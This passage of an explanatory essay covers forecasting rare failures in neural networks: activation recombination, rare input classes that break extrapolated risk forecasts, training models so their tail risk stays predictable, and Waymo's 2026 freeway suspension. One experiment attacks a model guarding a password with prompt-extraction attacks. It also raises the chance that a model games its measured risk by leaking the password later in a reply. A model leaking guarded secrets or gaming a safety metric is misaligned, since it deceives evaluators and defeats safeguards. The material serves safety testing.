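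Suppose a failure requires two independent conditions inside the network, each of which occurs in one input in 1,000. Both occur together once in a million inputs, so a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing a failure. But the sample should contain about ten inputs that meet each condition. If the tester splits every activation into two parts and pairs each first part with each second part, the sample yields 100 million combinations. About 100 of them meet both conditions, which gives the correct rate of one in a million.

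Wu and Hilton do this with the activations just before the model's output. They choose the two parts to be uncorrelated, then treat them as independent, which is a stronger assumption. The method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. A simpler version that fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score was barely better than always giving the same estimate.

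Wu and Hilton are still interested in this approach because finding a failing input can be impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input. No one can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

Recombining samples could reveal a failure on a rare input if that input combines activations that also occur separately in common inputs. This won't work for a rare input that produces activations no common input produces, because the samples won't contain them.

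### When rare inputs break the pattern

Forecasts based on ordinary inputs assume that the scores of rare inputs continue the same pattern. If a network processes rare inputs differently, as the capacity argument predicts, that assumption can fail for the inputs where the forecast matters most.

The tester in the earlier example forecast a failure chance of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of a million queries. Suppose that all the scores behind that forecast came from ordinary queries, and that one query in 100,000 belongs to a class with a 20% chance of failure. The test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no queries from that class.

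| One query in | Forecast chance of failure | Actual chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 |

The forecast is right for ordinary queries, and a tester who checked it with 10,000 queries would probably find no problem. At a billion queries a day, extending the same line to the whole tail implies about one failure every eight or nine days, but the actual rate is 2,000 failures a day.

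Uneven capacity alone can cause this. With the best placement in the two-stretch example, errors in the common half never exceed 0.000063. A test of 1,000 inputs usually contains only common ones, so a method like Junike and Oesting's would estimate a maximum error close to that value, even though errors in the rare half can be 40 times as large.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tested eleven language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters on real user prompts marked as toxic. It forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. This doesn't show that capacity was the cause, because the tail may have curved upwards without containing a separate class.

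#### A partial reply

Rarity is often a matter of degree. If the input density falls gradually, inputs 100 times rarer than the most common ones should have errors about six times as large under the best placement. Testing on these moderately rare inputs could warn of larger errors on rarer ones. This doesn't help with an isolated class, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* notes that harmful prompts and failing test cases tend to cluster into kinds.

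Scores also help once the test includes a few queries from the class. A test of a million queries should contain about ten of them. There is an 11% chance that none of the ten fails, but every one scores far above the line, so measuring scores would expose the class even then.

#### Checking for a separate class

The most direct check is to fit the line on a small random part of a large dataset and compare its predictions with the highest scores in the rest. In the example, the dataset would need several hundred thousand queries to be likely to contain the class.

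If a tester already suspects a class of queries, about a dozen examples are enough to check whether it follows the pattern. The tester estimates how common the class is and compares its failure chance with the line's forecast for that frequency. For a class that makes up one query in 100,000, the forecast failure chance is 2 × 10⁻⁷. If typical queries from the class have a failure chance of 0.2, a million times higher, the class clearly doesn't follow the pattern.

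To look for classes nobody suspects, a tester could sort a large pool of past queries by how unusual they are in the network's internal representation and score the most unusual ones first. Ten million queries would include about 100 from the class. If they were all among the most unusual 0.1%, the tester would need to score only 10,000 queries to find them. But this method misses classes that are absent from the pool and cases whose representations are not unusual, which could include the patient with giant cell myocarditis.

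### Training a model to keep the pattern

If scores on common inputs are of little use for predicting scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* therefore changes the model so that its scores on rare inputs follow the forecast line. Training on the worst groups lowers the model's losses on them, but doesn't aim to make the worst case predictable.

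The paper first separates the sources of forecast error. When the line is fitted to ten scores, random variation among the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low, and a rare class missing from the test makes it too low.

During training, the method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. It fits the line to the test set, compares the line with the highest deployment scores, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The model could also match the forecast by becoming riskier, so a safeguard discourages this. When the researchers trained without the safeguard and kept the split fixed, forecasts improved, but the highest chance of failure rose from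 about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

One experiment used a language model instructed never to reveal a password. An unusually effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model simply to lower its risk reduced that error by a factor of less than 6.

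In a simple navigation game where about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, the method reduced the forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for a higher reward did just as well. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

A model might learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. The researchers checked for this in models with 4 billion parameters. The password appeared in 388 of 8,064 longer replies before training and in none afterwards.

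The method needs large training sets that include the rare inputs, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of input that nobody has collected. The later test sets can be small. The method is therefore more useful for forecasting new examples of known kinds of failure than for discovering unknown kinds.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Driverless cars can perform well on average and still fail seriously in rare situations. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

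Waymo's overall record was very good. According to company figures reported in Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo put the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

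Even the average crash rate hides large differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

A count of injury crashes also leaves out the failure that worried the regulator, a car driving into a closed construction zone, unless someone is hurt. The rate per mile is misleading too, because most miles are nowhere near a closure. To judge the danger, a regulator would need to know how often the cars fail when they encounter one.

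The problem was also well known by November. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and began to resume them on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The group "freeway construction zones" may be too broad, like other named groups, because it includes many arrangements of signs, cones, workers and police cars.

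The suspension doesn't show that uneven capacity caused these failures. A car could enter a closed road because its map was out of date, its sensors missed a sign, or its planning software handled a correctly recognised sign badly. To attribute the failures to capacity, engineers would have to show that a larger network narrows the gap in performance between closures and equally difficult common scenes.
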